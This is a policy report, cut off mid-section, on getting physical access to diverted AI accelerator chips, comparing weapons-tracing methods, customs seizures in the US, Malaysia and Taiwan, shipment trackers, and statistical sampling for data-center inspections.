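# Getting physical access to diverted AI chips when there is no battlefield recovery

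## How weapons tracing gets its evidence, and why data-center chips leave none

AI accelerators are processors built to train or run artificial intelligence models, and modern data centers use them for heavy computing. The US government controls exports of the most powerful ones, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, place or use that the rules or the export licence forbid. The term also covers chips that a company or a state might one day move in breach of an international agreement on AI.

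To prove that a particular accelerator was diverted, an investigator would ideally examine it, read its serial number and ask the manufacturer who bought it. Investigators of illicit weapons already do this with rifles, missiles and drones recovered in war or by police. They trace each item, using its markings and sales records to reconstruct its path from the factory to the place where it was found. Tracing is an obvious model for AI chips, but it requires an object to examine, and accelerators in private data centers are not recovered the way weapons are.

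### How a trace works

Conflict Armament Research, an independent organization founded in 2011 and funded partly by the European Union and the US government, does much of the best-known weapons tracing. Its teams go to conflict areas, document illicit weapons, and try to identify where each one left lawful possession, who moved it, and by what route.

Weapons tracing starts with photographs. Conflict Armament Research's *Field Work*, an outline of its methods, says that teams photograph every item and record the date and coordinates of the site. The markings matter most. Small Arms Survey's *Gathering Arms and Ammunition Data in the Field*, a guide for researchers, advises photographing and writing down every marking, including those that seem insignificant, and taking twice as many pictures as seem necessary. Investigators seldom get a second chance to examine the weapons. Gramizzi (2014)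 noted in *Weapons Tracing in Conflict Theatres* that the owners may refuse to let an investigator back, or may move the weapons without notice.

The next step is the trace request, which Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research described to a committee that advises the US Commerce Department on export rules, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. The organization sends the manufacturer all the markings, photographs and contextual information it has, and allows 28 days for an answer. It then writes up what the manufacturer disclosed and gives the company another 28 days to comment on or correct the text. Some companies cooperate on condition that certain distributors are not named publicly, and the investigators accept this.

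A maker can often name only its own customer, and the item may have changed hands several times since. Gramizzi divided the whole process into five stages:

- identifying the weapon;
- confirming its identity with the manufacturing company or country;
- finding the first lawful recipient;
- following the later changes of custody;
- establishing how the weapon reached the party to the conflict, if that party was not the first recipient.

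The method works on civilian parts as well as on guns. Between September 2021 and June 2022, Conflict Armament Research documented the remains of 17 missile strikes in north-east Syria. Its investigators identified electromagnetic brakes from a company in the European Union inside the Turkish missiles. The brakes' stated end use was in medical vehicles.

Tracing also fails often. It needs a unique mark on the item and a register of each change of ownership, and both have to exist before the diversion. Gramizzi cited an INTERPOL figure that 70 percent of tracing requests made up to 2011 failed because the information in them was incomplete or wrong. Traffickers sometimes remove the serial number. When the sales records are gone, investigators can compare the item with other finds instead. *Tracking the illicit traffic in weapons* (Lewis, 2016) described how Conflict Armament Research used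 its database, iTrace, to match portable anti-aircraft missiles seized as far apart as Lebanon and Mali to batches it had recorded at one depot in Libya.

AI accelerators should be easier to trace than most items that weapons investigators examine. Few companies make them, each board normally has its own serial number, and the sales are recent enough for the paperwork to survive. But investigators have trouble getting hold of the chips.

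### Where investigators find the objects

Conflict Armament Research inspects weapons recovered by state security forces, surrendered by fighters when hostilities ended, hidden in caches, or still held by insurgents. It analysed more than 40,000 items recovered from Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's public database, *Foreign components in weapons*, lists 6,377 components from 214 weapons.

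However, much so-called battlefield evidence has never been on a battlefield. On 25 June 2025 the Yemeni National Resistance Forces, who oppose the Houthi movement, stopped a sailing vessel travelling from Djibouti to the Houthi-held port of Al-Salif, Yemen Monitor reported. CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, put the cargo at over 750 tons of munitions and hardware, including hundreds of missiles and drone engines, in *Yemeni Partners Successfully Interdict Massive Iranian Weapons Shipment Bound for the Houthis* (2025). A Conflict Armament Research team travelled to Yemen that July to document a sample.

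*Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, published by Conflict Armament Research in May 2026, covers more than 800 missile and drone components seized from boats. The organization's summary attributes them to Red Sea seizures in 2024 and 2025, while a passage The Jerusalem Post quoted from the study attributes all of them to the June 2025 seizure.

Interception preserved evidence that a missile strike would have destroyed. The weapons travelled as kits, with coded labels showing which system each part belonged to. The labels used Iranian missile names, such as "358" for the missile the Houthis call "Saqr". Some of the electronics were less than two years old. From this, the investigators concluded that the Houthis still depend on outside suppliers and that the supply network is working well.

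The same parts also show why markings need to be read with caution. They bore the brands of companies headquartered in at least 16 countries and territories, and the investigators could link only 5 percent of them to Iranian production. A brand identifies the company whose name is on a part, but not necessarily who made the part or which country it came from. Conflict Armament Research had already established through formal tracing that some components in such weapons were counterfeit. The evidence therefore does not support the conclusion in AlTaher (2026), *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran*, that the rest of the parts came from 16 other countries.

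The Yemeni case is partly encouraging for anyone who wants to examine AI chips, because it shows that inspectors can work without wreckage if they can reach the goods while they are outside the user's control. But an armed opponent of the Houthis controlled the vessel, had strong reasons to expose the supplier, and let outside investigators in. The seizure also does not show how many other cargoes got through.

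Inspectors with an international mandate still need a cooperative host. UN panels of experts, the outside specialists who monitor arms embargoes for the Security Council, have no legal authority over whoever holds the weapons. They have to negotiate access with states and armed groups, often with several ministries and commanders in turn. Such access can produce good evidence. In 2013, the panel on Côte d'Ivoire inspected the national stockpile, found two lots of Brazilian-made launchers for non-lethal rockets, and traced them to a sale to the presidential security services of neighbouring Burkina Faso. Because the launchers were in a government store, the inspection is a closer parallel to a data center visit than a battlefield recovery is.

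### Chip, board, server and rack

An accelerator is a processor packaged with stacks of fast memory, small enough to hold in one hand. A manufacturer fixes it to a board, which supplies power and connections and normally carries the serial number. The board goes into a server, a metal case that also contains ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. A common server for training AI models holds eight accelerators and weighs more than 100 kilograms. Servers sit in racks, which are cabinets somewhat taller than a person. In some recent designs, the whole rack works as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72, for example, links 72 accelerators in a single liquid-cooled cabinet.

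This construction slows an inspector's job. A label on the outside of a server identifies only the case, since a technician can replace the boards inside it, and a board may have passed through several servers. Software can report a board's number while the machine is running, but the operator controls that software. Reading the number off the board itself generally requires shutting down and opening the machine, and in a liquid-cooled rack it may also require disconnecting the coolant. Even an owner with nothing to hide could object to the disruption.

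Ordinary use does not bring data-center chips within an outsider's reach. A missile travels to its target and a rifle goes wherever the fighter goes, so both end up where an enemy can collect them. A server stays in one room with the power and cooling it needs, and its users connect to it over a network, possibly from another country. Running a server also doesn't use it up. Large cloud companies typically depreciate their servers over about five or six years, and an owner who cannot easily buy replacements because of export controls has a reason to keep old machines running longer.

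A side that captures a weapon in war gains by publicly showing who supplied it, but a chip in a data center is often held by the party that the evidence would incriminate, or by a landlord who depends on that party's business. The host state, where the hardware sits, decides whether anyone may enter against the owner's wishes, and it may itself be the customer.

### What handling the hardware can prove

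An investigator who can open, read and test an accelerator can confirm that the chip exists and is in a particular building on a particular day. The investigator can also check whether it is genuine, rather than a counterfeit or an older part under a new lid, and whether its label matches the number stored in its electronics and its performance under test. A photograph or a list of serial numbers leaves these points open.

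A list of serial numbers doesn't prove that whoever compiled it saw the chips, because anyone with the invoices can copy real numbers onto it. A photograph is better evidence, but the photographer may have taken it somewhere other than the claimed location, or photographed the same rack several times. For reasons like these, Conflict Armament Research occasionally uses pictures from social media but does not base investigations on them. Small Arms Survey says that retrieving physical samples may be the ideal standard of evidence but is often beyond researchers' reach.

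Doubts about authenticity come up in practice. The Insider's Russian-language report *В российских беспилотниках и ракетах, атакующих Украину, нашли новые европейские комплектующие* describes a transistor found in the wreck of a Geran-4 drone shot down near Kyiv. The transistor had the mark of the German chipmaker Infineon and a date code of June 2025. Infineon replied that the part was most probably a fake. A photograph will rarely resolve such a dispute, but a laboratory that has the part can open it and compare the silicon with a genuine one.

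However, investigators can trace some objects from photographs alone, without handling them. Most of what Conflict Armament Research collects in the field is photographs, which carry weight because its own staff, or local collectors it trained, saw the object in person. The Insider described how journalists worked from photographs of eight SIM cards taken out of Russian drones. The cards belonged to a brand of the Lithuanian operator Tele2, which confirmed that buyers had activated them in 2024. A data-center inspector may therefore most need a trustworthy person in the room with permission to open the case, and may not need to take a chip away.

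Examining a chip does not by itself show that it was diverted. The investigator also needs records from the manufacturer and any resellers.

### AI modules in drones and missiles

One form of AI hardware, the compact computer used in robots and cameras, does turn up in wreckage. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine announced in *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) that its specialists had identified one such computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, in a new Russian cruise missile. A year earlier, according to Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025), the agency had described the V2U, a strike drone whose computing system used the same family of module. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*, which relays New York Times reporting, adds recoveries from drones that Russian forces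 tested in Zaporizhzhia.

These claims are credible, although they come from a country at war that has an interest in embarrassing Russia's suppliers. Ukraine's domestic intelligence agency showed the New York Times reporters two guidance systems with damaged but recognizable Jetson parts, and Nvidia's published replies did not dispute the identification.

However, the modules are poor evidence that data-center accelerators will surface in the same way. A drone has to recognize its target in flight, so it carries the computer on board, where the enemy can recover it. The module is also cheap and common. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* mentions a German shop that sells one version for €685. Nvidia says the Jetson Orin is not export-controlled, although the United States restricts exports to Russia for military use.

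Having the module in hand did not complete the trace either. Tom's Hardware used the markings on the missile's chip to date its packaging to March 2025, but it remains publicly unclear how the Russian military got the modules. The circuit board from the drones was stamped "Made in China", and Nvidia said that it cannot track its products after sale and that many resellers offer used Jetsons. A data-center accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and should leave more paperwork than a €685 module, but an inspector who reached one could still find no record of how it got there.

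### Where access could come from

Without battlefield recovery, inspectors need another way to reach diverted chips. Customs officers and police could seize AI servers on the way to the buyer, much as the Yemeni forces seized missiles. Inspectors could enter data centers under the conditions of an export licence or under a treaty. They could also wait for the hardware to come out, when a board breaks, the owner sells old servers, or a recycler takes them. Technicians and managers who work with the equipment every day could report it or hand over proof. Another view is that nobody needs to touch the chips because sales records and electronic checks of their location would reveal enough. Whichever approach a government prefers, it will have to work out who can require access when the owner, and perhaps the host state, refuses, and how much of the diverted hardware it would ever reach.

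## The case for seizing chips in transit

On its way from the factory to the data center, an AI server spends days or weeks with truck drivers, warehouse staff, airlines and freight forwarders (companies that arrange shipping for others), none of whom own it. During that time, an inspector doesn't need the eventual user's permission to look at it. Customs officers can already legally open cargo that crosses a border, and they do so daily to look for drugs, counterfeits and unpaid duty. Opening a crate also doesn't interrupt anyone's work, as opening a running server would.

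The law on export paperwork also helps. Exporters have to describe their goods to the authorities, and an honest description of a restricted accelerator raises the question of a licence. Smugglers therefore tend to lie on the form, which can be an offence even if nobody can prove where the chips were going. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted an Nvidia manager over servers smuggled to China and sought five years in prison for forgery and breach of trust, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*.

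Seizing chips in transit also keeps them from the buyer. Inspectors in a data center might learn more about who used a chip, but by then the user may have had it for years.

### A seizure step by step

Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, gives an unusually detailed account of a seizure at a warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey, in May 2025. The document is a sworn statement by a special agent of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. It supports charges against Benlin Yuan, the head of an IT company in Virginia. A second agent's statement, O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, supports charges against Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman. The Wire China reported that both men have pleaded not guilty, so what follows about them is allegation.

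Customs officers and export agents can open only a small part of the cargo that passes them, so they must first choose what to inspect. In Secaucus they had a tip from a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse, who told agents on 10 May that 14 pallets were waiting there and 26 more were on the way. The export records also contained warning signs. Since 12 March, a New York shipping company had been filing exports of "adapter groups" and similar goods to an air freight facility near Toronto's airport, with the export classification left blank. Agents looked up these filings in May, the same month as the tip, so the paperwork alone may not have attracted attention.

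The next step is to see the goods. On 12 May an undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse and watched two men cover Nvidia labels with new ones reading "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. One told him the change was for "export purposes". According to O'Neill, Gong recruited such workers through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". A member of the chat asked for the chip's measurements so the new labels would cover both the barcode and the Nvidia trademark. Two weeks before the agent's visit, the group reported finishing 60 units in a day.

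Agents then need legal grounds to hold the cargo. Here the goods required a licence for export to China, and BIS found neither a licence nor an application for one. On 13 May agents moved everything to a government-controlled warehouse.

While the shipment was in custody, the people waiting for it thought that the undercover agent had stolen it, and one of them offered him $1 million for its return. They insisted on checking the goods before paying. On 27 May, six inspectors whom Yuan had allegedly organized opened every box while undercover agents watched. The money arrived in a bank account that the government had set up. When three trucks came for the cargo the next morning, BIS agents detained the cargo.

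The examination produced an inventory, which Fox set out:

- 91 Nvidia H200 baseboards, each carrying eight accelerators;
- 20 Nvidia A100 baseboards;
- 31 Supermicro servers, 25 of them listed as fitted with A100 baseboards;
- 14 boxes of H200 units, ten to a box;
- 23 Nvidia baseboards of unknown part and model, because of the altered labels.

BIS put the value at about $30.3 million. The 23 boards it could not identify were probably A100s. The smugglers' packing list gave 43 A100 modules, which equals those 23 plus the 20 A100 baseboards that BIS did identify, and the other totals match as well. But an investigator cannot tell from the model who bought a particular board. That requires the serial number, which can be recovered by peeling off the new sticker, if the old one is still underneath, or by powering up the board and reading the number stored in its electronics.

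Investigators can then send the serial number to the maker, which can quickly identify the customer. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte matched serial numbers to a Malaysian customer within three days of a press report, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Those numbers came from documents, and nobody had seized the machines. Without the maker's help, the agents in Secaucus had little evidence to work with. An invoice in one pallet listed an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s. Two shipping documents in discarded packaging listed a Massachusetts retailer as the seller. The new labels read "Made in Taiwan". None of the documents or labels mentioned China, where the agents believed the goods were going.

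Detention is temporary. The authorities normally have to return the goods if the owner can show a licence or that none was needed. Otherwise the government can seek forfeiture, which would make the goods its property. Fox described the alleged conspirators working out a false compliance story to get the shipment released.

The Secaucus goods were part of a wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors made public in December 2025. By then, a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas said in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* that authorities had seized more than $50 million in advanced accelerators. A US Department of Justice release with the same title described the $50 million as "Nvidia technologies and cash", so the hardware alone was worth less than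 the total.

### Malaysia and Taiwan

US agents made the Secaucus seizure before the goods left the country. Malaysia has shown that a transit state can do the same. On 5 June 2026 customs officers inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport, where goods can be held for onward shipment without import duty. They found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips, worth an estimated RM52.9 million (about $13 million), Malay Mail reported. The shipper had declared them as "computer components", and they were due to leave for another Asian country.

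On 15 October officers found 30 more servers in the same zone, worth RM49.5 million ($12.1 million), this time declared as "electronic components". The airport's customs director linked both shipments to one syndicate and to at least five cases worth more than RM100 million in total, according to CNA's *AI chips worth US$12.1 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. The two published seizures add up to RM102.4 million, so either the remaining cases were small or the true total is well above RM100 million. As of 28 October the authorities had reported no arrests, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*.

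Malaysia acted under a rule it introduced in 2025 after pressure from Washington. The rule requires a permit to export, transit or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026). Covering transit matters because a server that only changes planes in Kuala Lumpur never formally enters the Malaysian market.

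The legal basis for seizure is less solid than this suggests. Malaysian customs investigated the June case under Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers restricted activities and "unlisted items", meaning goods not on the country's own control list. Malay Mail also described a narrower duty: anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that advanced AI chips may serve a restricted activity must notify the trade ministry at least 30 days before moving them. A forwarder could claim to have suspected nothing. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) even reports that the government admitted it lacks specific laws against physically re-exporting chips. The reports are compatible if Malaysia has been relying on a general clause because it has no law written for chips. In that case, a false customs declaration is especially useful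 to prosecutors, because they can prove it without having to show what the forwarder suspected.

Taiwan's seizure came earlier in the journey. In May 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung arrested three people and seized 50 Supermicro servers with falsified documents. The servers were heading for Hong Kong through Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan authorities arrest three on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China*. The count had risen to 56 by the August indictment. Prosecutors alleged that these were the last of 130 servers sold to the Taiwanese company Flying Tiger, and that the group had already got the other 74 to China, some directly and some through Japan or Indonesia.

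The maker, Supermicro (2026), said it had worked closely with the authorities in this case. It said the buyers had obtained the machines by deception after it sold them to an authorized reseller, and that its vetting had exceeded what governments require. Three months later, prosecutors indicted two of its senior employees but did not accuse the company itself. A maker is the best source on who bought a server, but some of its staff may have been involved in the sale.

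All of these seizures took place in the United States or in countries whose governments had reason to help enforce US controls. As with a data center, an outside inspector cannot get access to the crates if the state they are in is indifferent or is itself the customer.

### Who may examine what customs has seized

Once a state has seized a shipment, it also decides who else may look at it. Export controls are national law, and they do not generally oblige the seizing state to let foreign experts in, publish serial numbers or tell other governments what it found. The amount made public has varied widely:

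| Seizure | Hardware | Chip models made public | Route made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secaucus, May 2025 | 111 identified baseboards, 31 servers and other parts | H200 and A100 | From US sellers towards China |
| Taiwan, May 2026 | 50 servers, later 56 | B300, at the indictment | Taiwan to China through Japan |
| Kuala Lumpur, June 2026 | 72 servers | None | To an unnamed Asian country |
| Kuala Lumpur, October 2026 | 30 servers | None | From one unnamed Asian country to another |

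None of these announcements listed the chips' serial numbers. The American and Taiwanese details became public because prosecutors had to set out a case against named people. In Malaysia, where the investigation was still open, customs declined to give the chips' origin or destination. Tom's Hardware reported in *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* that the chip type, country of manufacture and intended recipient were unknown.

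The June servers were valued at about RM735,000 each and the October ones at RM1.65 million, which suggests that the October servers were a newer or better-equipped model. A part number would identify the model much more precisely. Another state trying to find servers from the same sale would need the serial numbers before the remaining machines are moved again.

By late November, Malaysian customs had seized 102 servers. If the labels were intact, the servers' makers could presumably have traced the first buyer of each one. But Malaysia's trade minister was still publicly urging Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, The Rakyat Post reported. Malaysia may have given the serial numbers to Washington or the makers in private, and it has good reasons not to reveal the state of its investigation to a syndicate.

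United Nations practice on arms embargoes offers a more open model. In July 2013 Panama stopped the Chong Chon Gang, a North Korean cargo ship on its way from Cuba, suspecting that it was carrying drugs. Under about 200,000 bags of sugar, officers found Cuban weapons, including two MiG-21 fighter aircraft and parts of anti-aircraft missile systems. Panama reported the find to the Security Council and let the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea examine the cargo that August. The panel also went through the ship's records and published its findings the following year, concluding that the shipment had violated the embargo. In July 2014 the Council's sanctions committee blacklisted the company that operated the ship.

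Panama was partly meeting its obligations under Security Council Resolution 1874, adopted in 2009. The resolution called on states to inspect suspicious cargo bound to or from North Korea, required them to seize prohibited items and report promptly to the sanctions committee, and urged but did not require them to cooperate with the panel. The arrangement proved fragile when Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024 and the panel stopped work soon afterwards.

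No equivalent resolution covers AI chips. An international agreement on AI could copy the reporting duty and let the seizing state keep the servers. The state would have to send photographs and serial numbers to a common body within a fixed time. This would be much easier to accept than admitting foreign inspectors to a data center, because the state would be disclosing somebody else's smuggled goods. It might still refuse if the evidence pointed to one of its own companies.

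### Finding out who the chips were for

A more serious objection to relying on seizures is that the chips never reach their intended user. An inspector can establish what they are, who sold them and where the papers said they were going, but not how they were used, because nobody has used them yet. The intended user can also deny having ordered them.

Seizing a shipment does not always show who would have used the goods or for what purpose. Fox identified the final customer for some of the Secaucus goods as a Hong Kong logistics company, which was more likely a middleman than a data center operator. Taiwanese prosecutors described two Chinese buyers, but the published accounts do not name them. Malaysian customs has not named a country. The Chong Chon Gang panel had the whole cargo and the ship's papers, but Cuba still disputed the purpose of the shipment, maintaining that the weapons were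 obsolete and were going to North Korea only to be repaired and returned. A government occasionally settles the matter itself, as Libya did when it gave up its nuclear program after centrifuge parts were seized from the ship BBC China in 2003, but investigators cannot count on that.

How much this matters depends on what the evidence is for. To convict a smuggler, prosecutors usually need to prove only an unlicensed export or a false document, though the final user's name helps. The Chong Chon Gang panel could likewise find a violation without accepting or disproving every part of Cuba's account, since the embargo covered the transfer itself. The problem is much greater if one government wants to show that another has broken an agreement on AI, because servers seized at an airport do not prove that the destination state ordered them or knew about them.

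Investigators can identify more of the network by holding the goods and waiting for someone to ask about them. The agents in New Jersey learned much of what they know about the customers this way, from the people who came to check the boxes and the wire transfer that followed. The trick worked because the buyers believed they were dealing with a thief, and it would be difficult to repeat now that the court papers describe it.

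Agents can instead let the shipment continue with a tracker inside. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had been doing this secretly with advanced chips. They tracked only selected shipments already under investigation, according to Fortune (2025), and US law enforcement had used trackers on other goods for decades. If a tracker shows that a server declared for Malaysia is in Shenzhen, agents have evidence that the declaration was false, and they know which forwarders handled the server on the way.

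Agents hide the trackers in the packaging or sometimes in the server itself, and some trackers are as large as a smartphone, according to Outlook Business' *US Embeds Location Trackers in AI Chip Shipments*, which summarizes the Reuters report. Some installations need a judge's warrant, while others need only administrative approval. Two people told Reuters about a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the box and smaller ones inside the packaging and the machines, according to The American Bazaar. Supply-chain sources assumed that BIS was responsible, possibly with Homeland Security Investigations or the FBI. How often the agencies do this is unknown.

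Smugglers know about the trackers. Industry sources in China said they routinely check diverted shipments for them, and in one US case the alleged conspirators warned each other to "look carefully". A tracker in the cardboard is useless once someone throws the box away. Even a tracker that survives inside the server may only narrow the location to a building with dozens of tenants.

Trackers also force investigators to choose between seizing the chip and learning its destination. If they seize the server at the port, they can open and test it but may never learn where it was going. If they let it go, they may learn the city, but by then the hardware is probably in a country where US agents cannot collect it. A cooperative transit state can make this tradeoff less severe by letting the shipment travel one more stage before seizing it. The two governments have to plan this in advance, and they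 risk losing the goods if the smugglers change the route.

Seized goods can also help investigators identify shipments they missed. After finding the SANDKYAN labels in Secaucus, agents searched older shipping papers for the same false description. They found a March 2025 record of three pallets of "Sandkyan Adapter Group", 23 pieces in all, addressed to the Hong Kong logistics company. Fox concluded that these were Nvidia accelerators too. If he was right, they have probably been running in a data center for some time, and an inspector would have to get inside it to examine them.

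## The case for inspecting data centers, and how inspectors have been deceived

Going inside a data center is the surest way to connect a particular chip with the company that operates it. A server there normally has a user, unlike a seized server, which has never had one. An invoice shows that somebody bought the chip, and a hidden tracker may show which building it went to. An inspector inside can see whose part of the building the server is in, what it is connected to and whether it is running, and can question the technicians who installed it.

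Inspectors can also examine hardware that crossed the border long ago. Customs officers usually get one chance to open a crate, but a server stays in its rack for years, so an inspector who misses it this year may find it next year. Visits also make cheating harder, because a buyer who expects an inspection can't just send every server onward the day it arrives. The buyer has to keep the servers or produce something that looks like them.

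These advantages depend on visiting the place where the chips are, but export officials normally visit the place where the buyer said they would be. If someone has diverted the chips elsewhere, the officials can at best discover that they are missing.

### What researchers have proposed

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways of checking whether states comply with a future AI agreement. In its design for data centers, inspectors record each chip's unique identifier and check it against the site's declared inventory. They also look for tampering, add up the site's total computing power, confirm that it uses only approved chip models, and examine the records of large training runs. An agreement could provide for periodic visits, inspectors permanently on site, or challenge inspections, which another party can request at short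 notice when it suspects a violation.

Some of these checks need hardware that doesn't yet exist in the required form. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity in order to find out whether a data center had trained a forbidden model. They also expect cheats to hide unauthorized hardware and doctor the logs.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, drew on nuclear inspections, in which states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors verify the declarations by measurement and surveillance. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems that states had widely adopted, but an earlier system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. For AI chips, Baker therefore considered separately how states might get chips to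 undeclared locations, run them there, or tamper with chips at known sites.

Baker roughly estimated that if the rules covered only the heavy computing done in data centers, inspections would be about as expensive and disruptive as those states already accept for nuclear facilities, or less so. That depends on finding ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them, which Baker regarded as major preparatory work. Both proposals also assume an agreement that lets inspectors in, and no such agreement exists.

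### End-use checks today

For now, the nearest thing to a data center inspection is the end-use check, a visit by BIS officials to confirm that an exported item is at the location and with the user the exporter declared. BIS does some checks before granting a licence, mainly to find out whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. Checks after delivery are called post-shipment verifications. The State Department has a similar program for arms exports, called Blue Lantern, which Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting to AI hardware.

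The program is small. In the early 2020s BIS completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year worldwide, on everything from machine tools to laboratory equipment. It had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and one of them, based in Singapore, covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Agents also travel from the United States to do further checks. Even with more staff, BIS could visit only a small fraction of the buyers of controlled goods.

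The number of checks is also a poor measure of how thorough they are, because BIS can count a visit as one check whether the officer looks at a single machine or a warehouse of thousands of servers. An officer who has one day and is accompanied by a translator and a host government official will probably look at the goods, compare some labels with the export papers and interview the manager. This is often enough to expose a buyer with an empty office, but much less effective against one who has prepared for the visit.

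### A full inspection

No government has publicly described a complete inspection of AI servers, but the research proposals and ordinary auditing practice suggest how it would go.

Before the visit, the operator declares all its servers, listing the serial numbers of each server's case and boards, its position in the rack and the customer using it. The inspectors also get sales records from the makers and resellers, because a dishonest operator can leave diverted servers off its own list. If the sellers' records show 2,000 servers and the operator declares 1,800, the inspectors can start investigating the discrepancy before the visit.

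On arrival, inspectors check whether the building has enough power for the servers in the inventory. A server with eight recent accelerators can draw around 10 kilowatts, so 2,000 such servers need some 20 megawatts, plus more for cooling. A site with a much smaller power supply cannot be running them all. The operator may say that some are in storage, which happens when a data center opens late. But it is strange for a company to leave scarce hardware in boxes for many months as it loses value.

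The inspectors then randomly choose which servers on the combined list to open, announce the choice only once they are on site, and go straight to the machines. If the operator chose the servers, it could show only good ones. With a few hours' warning, its staff could move the labels.

Choosing whole racks is quicker, but it can make inspectors much less likely to find fakes. Suppose one rack in ten is full of fake servers. Inspectors who pick four racks at random and open all eight servers in each have only about a 34 percent chance of finding a fake. If they instead pick 32 individual servers at random from across the building, the chance is about 97 percent.

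Technicians shut down each chosen server, remove the drives that hold customers' data and open the case while the inspectors watch. The inspectors count and photograph the accelerators and read the labels on the boards. They then start the machine with their own software and read the serial number stored in the electronics. The network cable stays unplugged during this test so that no other computer can supply the serial number.

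Someone may have altered the stored number as well. A stronger test uses a secret key that the maker builds into the chip, as Nvidia does in its recent data-center accelerators. The inspectors send the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the maker's records show which chip the signature came from, even if the sticker was copied from another chip.

The inspectors also need to check that the accelerator can compute. They can do this in minutes by giving it a calculation that is large enough to fill its memory and whose answer and normal running time they know. A replica cannot do the calculation at all, and an older chip under a new lid will be too slow or run out of memory.

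Next, the inspectors send the identifiers to the maker, which compares them with its sales records and with the numbers inspectors have read at other sites. The inspectors close each case with a numbered seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. Wasil and colleagues cite the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on nuclear material as a precedent. Data centers would have to break the seals fairly often to replace failed boards and fans, so the operator would need to record every repair and keep the broken seal.

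Finally, the inspectors return without warning to examine the seals and draw a new random sample, because the first visit shows only where the servers were that day.

### How many servers to open

Inspectors don't have to open everything. If an operator declares N servers, of which D are missing or false, and the inspectors check n of them at random, the probability that they find at least one bad server is:

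1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of samples of n servers that the inspectors could draw from the N on the list, and C(N − D, n) is the number of those samples that contain only good servers. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of drawing only good servers, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of catching the operator.

A realistic value for N comes from a US criminal case over servers made by Supermicro. The company's own compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers at a customer in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). This was an audit by the manufacturer and not, as the article's summary might suggest, the later government inspection. The number comes from a brief news article, so it is best treated as an example. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least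 one bad server among 2,107, inspectors would need these samples:

| Missing or false servers | Servers to check |
|---|---|
| All 2,107 | 1 |
| Half (1,053) | 5 |
| 10 percent (211) | 29 |
| 5 percent (105) | 58 |
| 1 percent (21) | 279 |
| One server | 2,002 |

Large-scale cheating is therefore easy to detect, and the size of the site hardly matters. With 17,000 servers instead of 2,107, inspectors would still need to check only 29 to find a 10 percent shortfall. Small-scale cheating is harder to detect. An operator that diverts 21 of 2,107 servers has about a 75 percent chance of getting past a 29-server sample. Inspectors could check a fresh sample of 29 on each visit, but they would need about ten visits to raise the overall chance of detection to 95 percent.

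The cost to the operator is modest. If each server is offline for three hours and an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, checking 29 eight-accelerator servers costs about $2,100 in lost rent, and checking 279 costs about $20,000. Inspectors' time is a tighter constraint. A team testing one server at a time would need 11 eight-hour days for the small sample and more than 100 for the large one, so in practice it would have to test several at once.

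The formula assumes that the inspectors will recognize a bad server when they examine it. Suppose the operator has replaced 211 servers with replicas bearing the original serial numbers, and the inspectors read only the labels. They cannot identify any of the replicas as bad, so D in the formula is zero, the two C terms are equal, and the probability of detection is 1 − 1 = 0, even if they read all 2,107 labels. With a test that exposes half of the replicas examined, they would need to check about 60 servers to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the 10 percent shortfall.

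### The dummy servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker who worked with them. The case is separate from the Taiwanese prosecution over 130 servers.

Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, posed as the user of about $2.5 billion worth of servers it bought in 2024 and 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a logistics company repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

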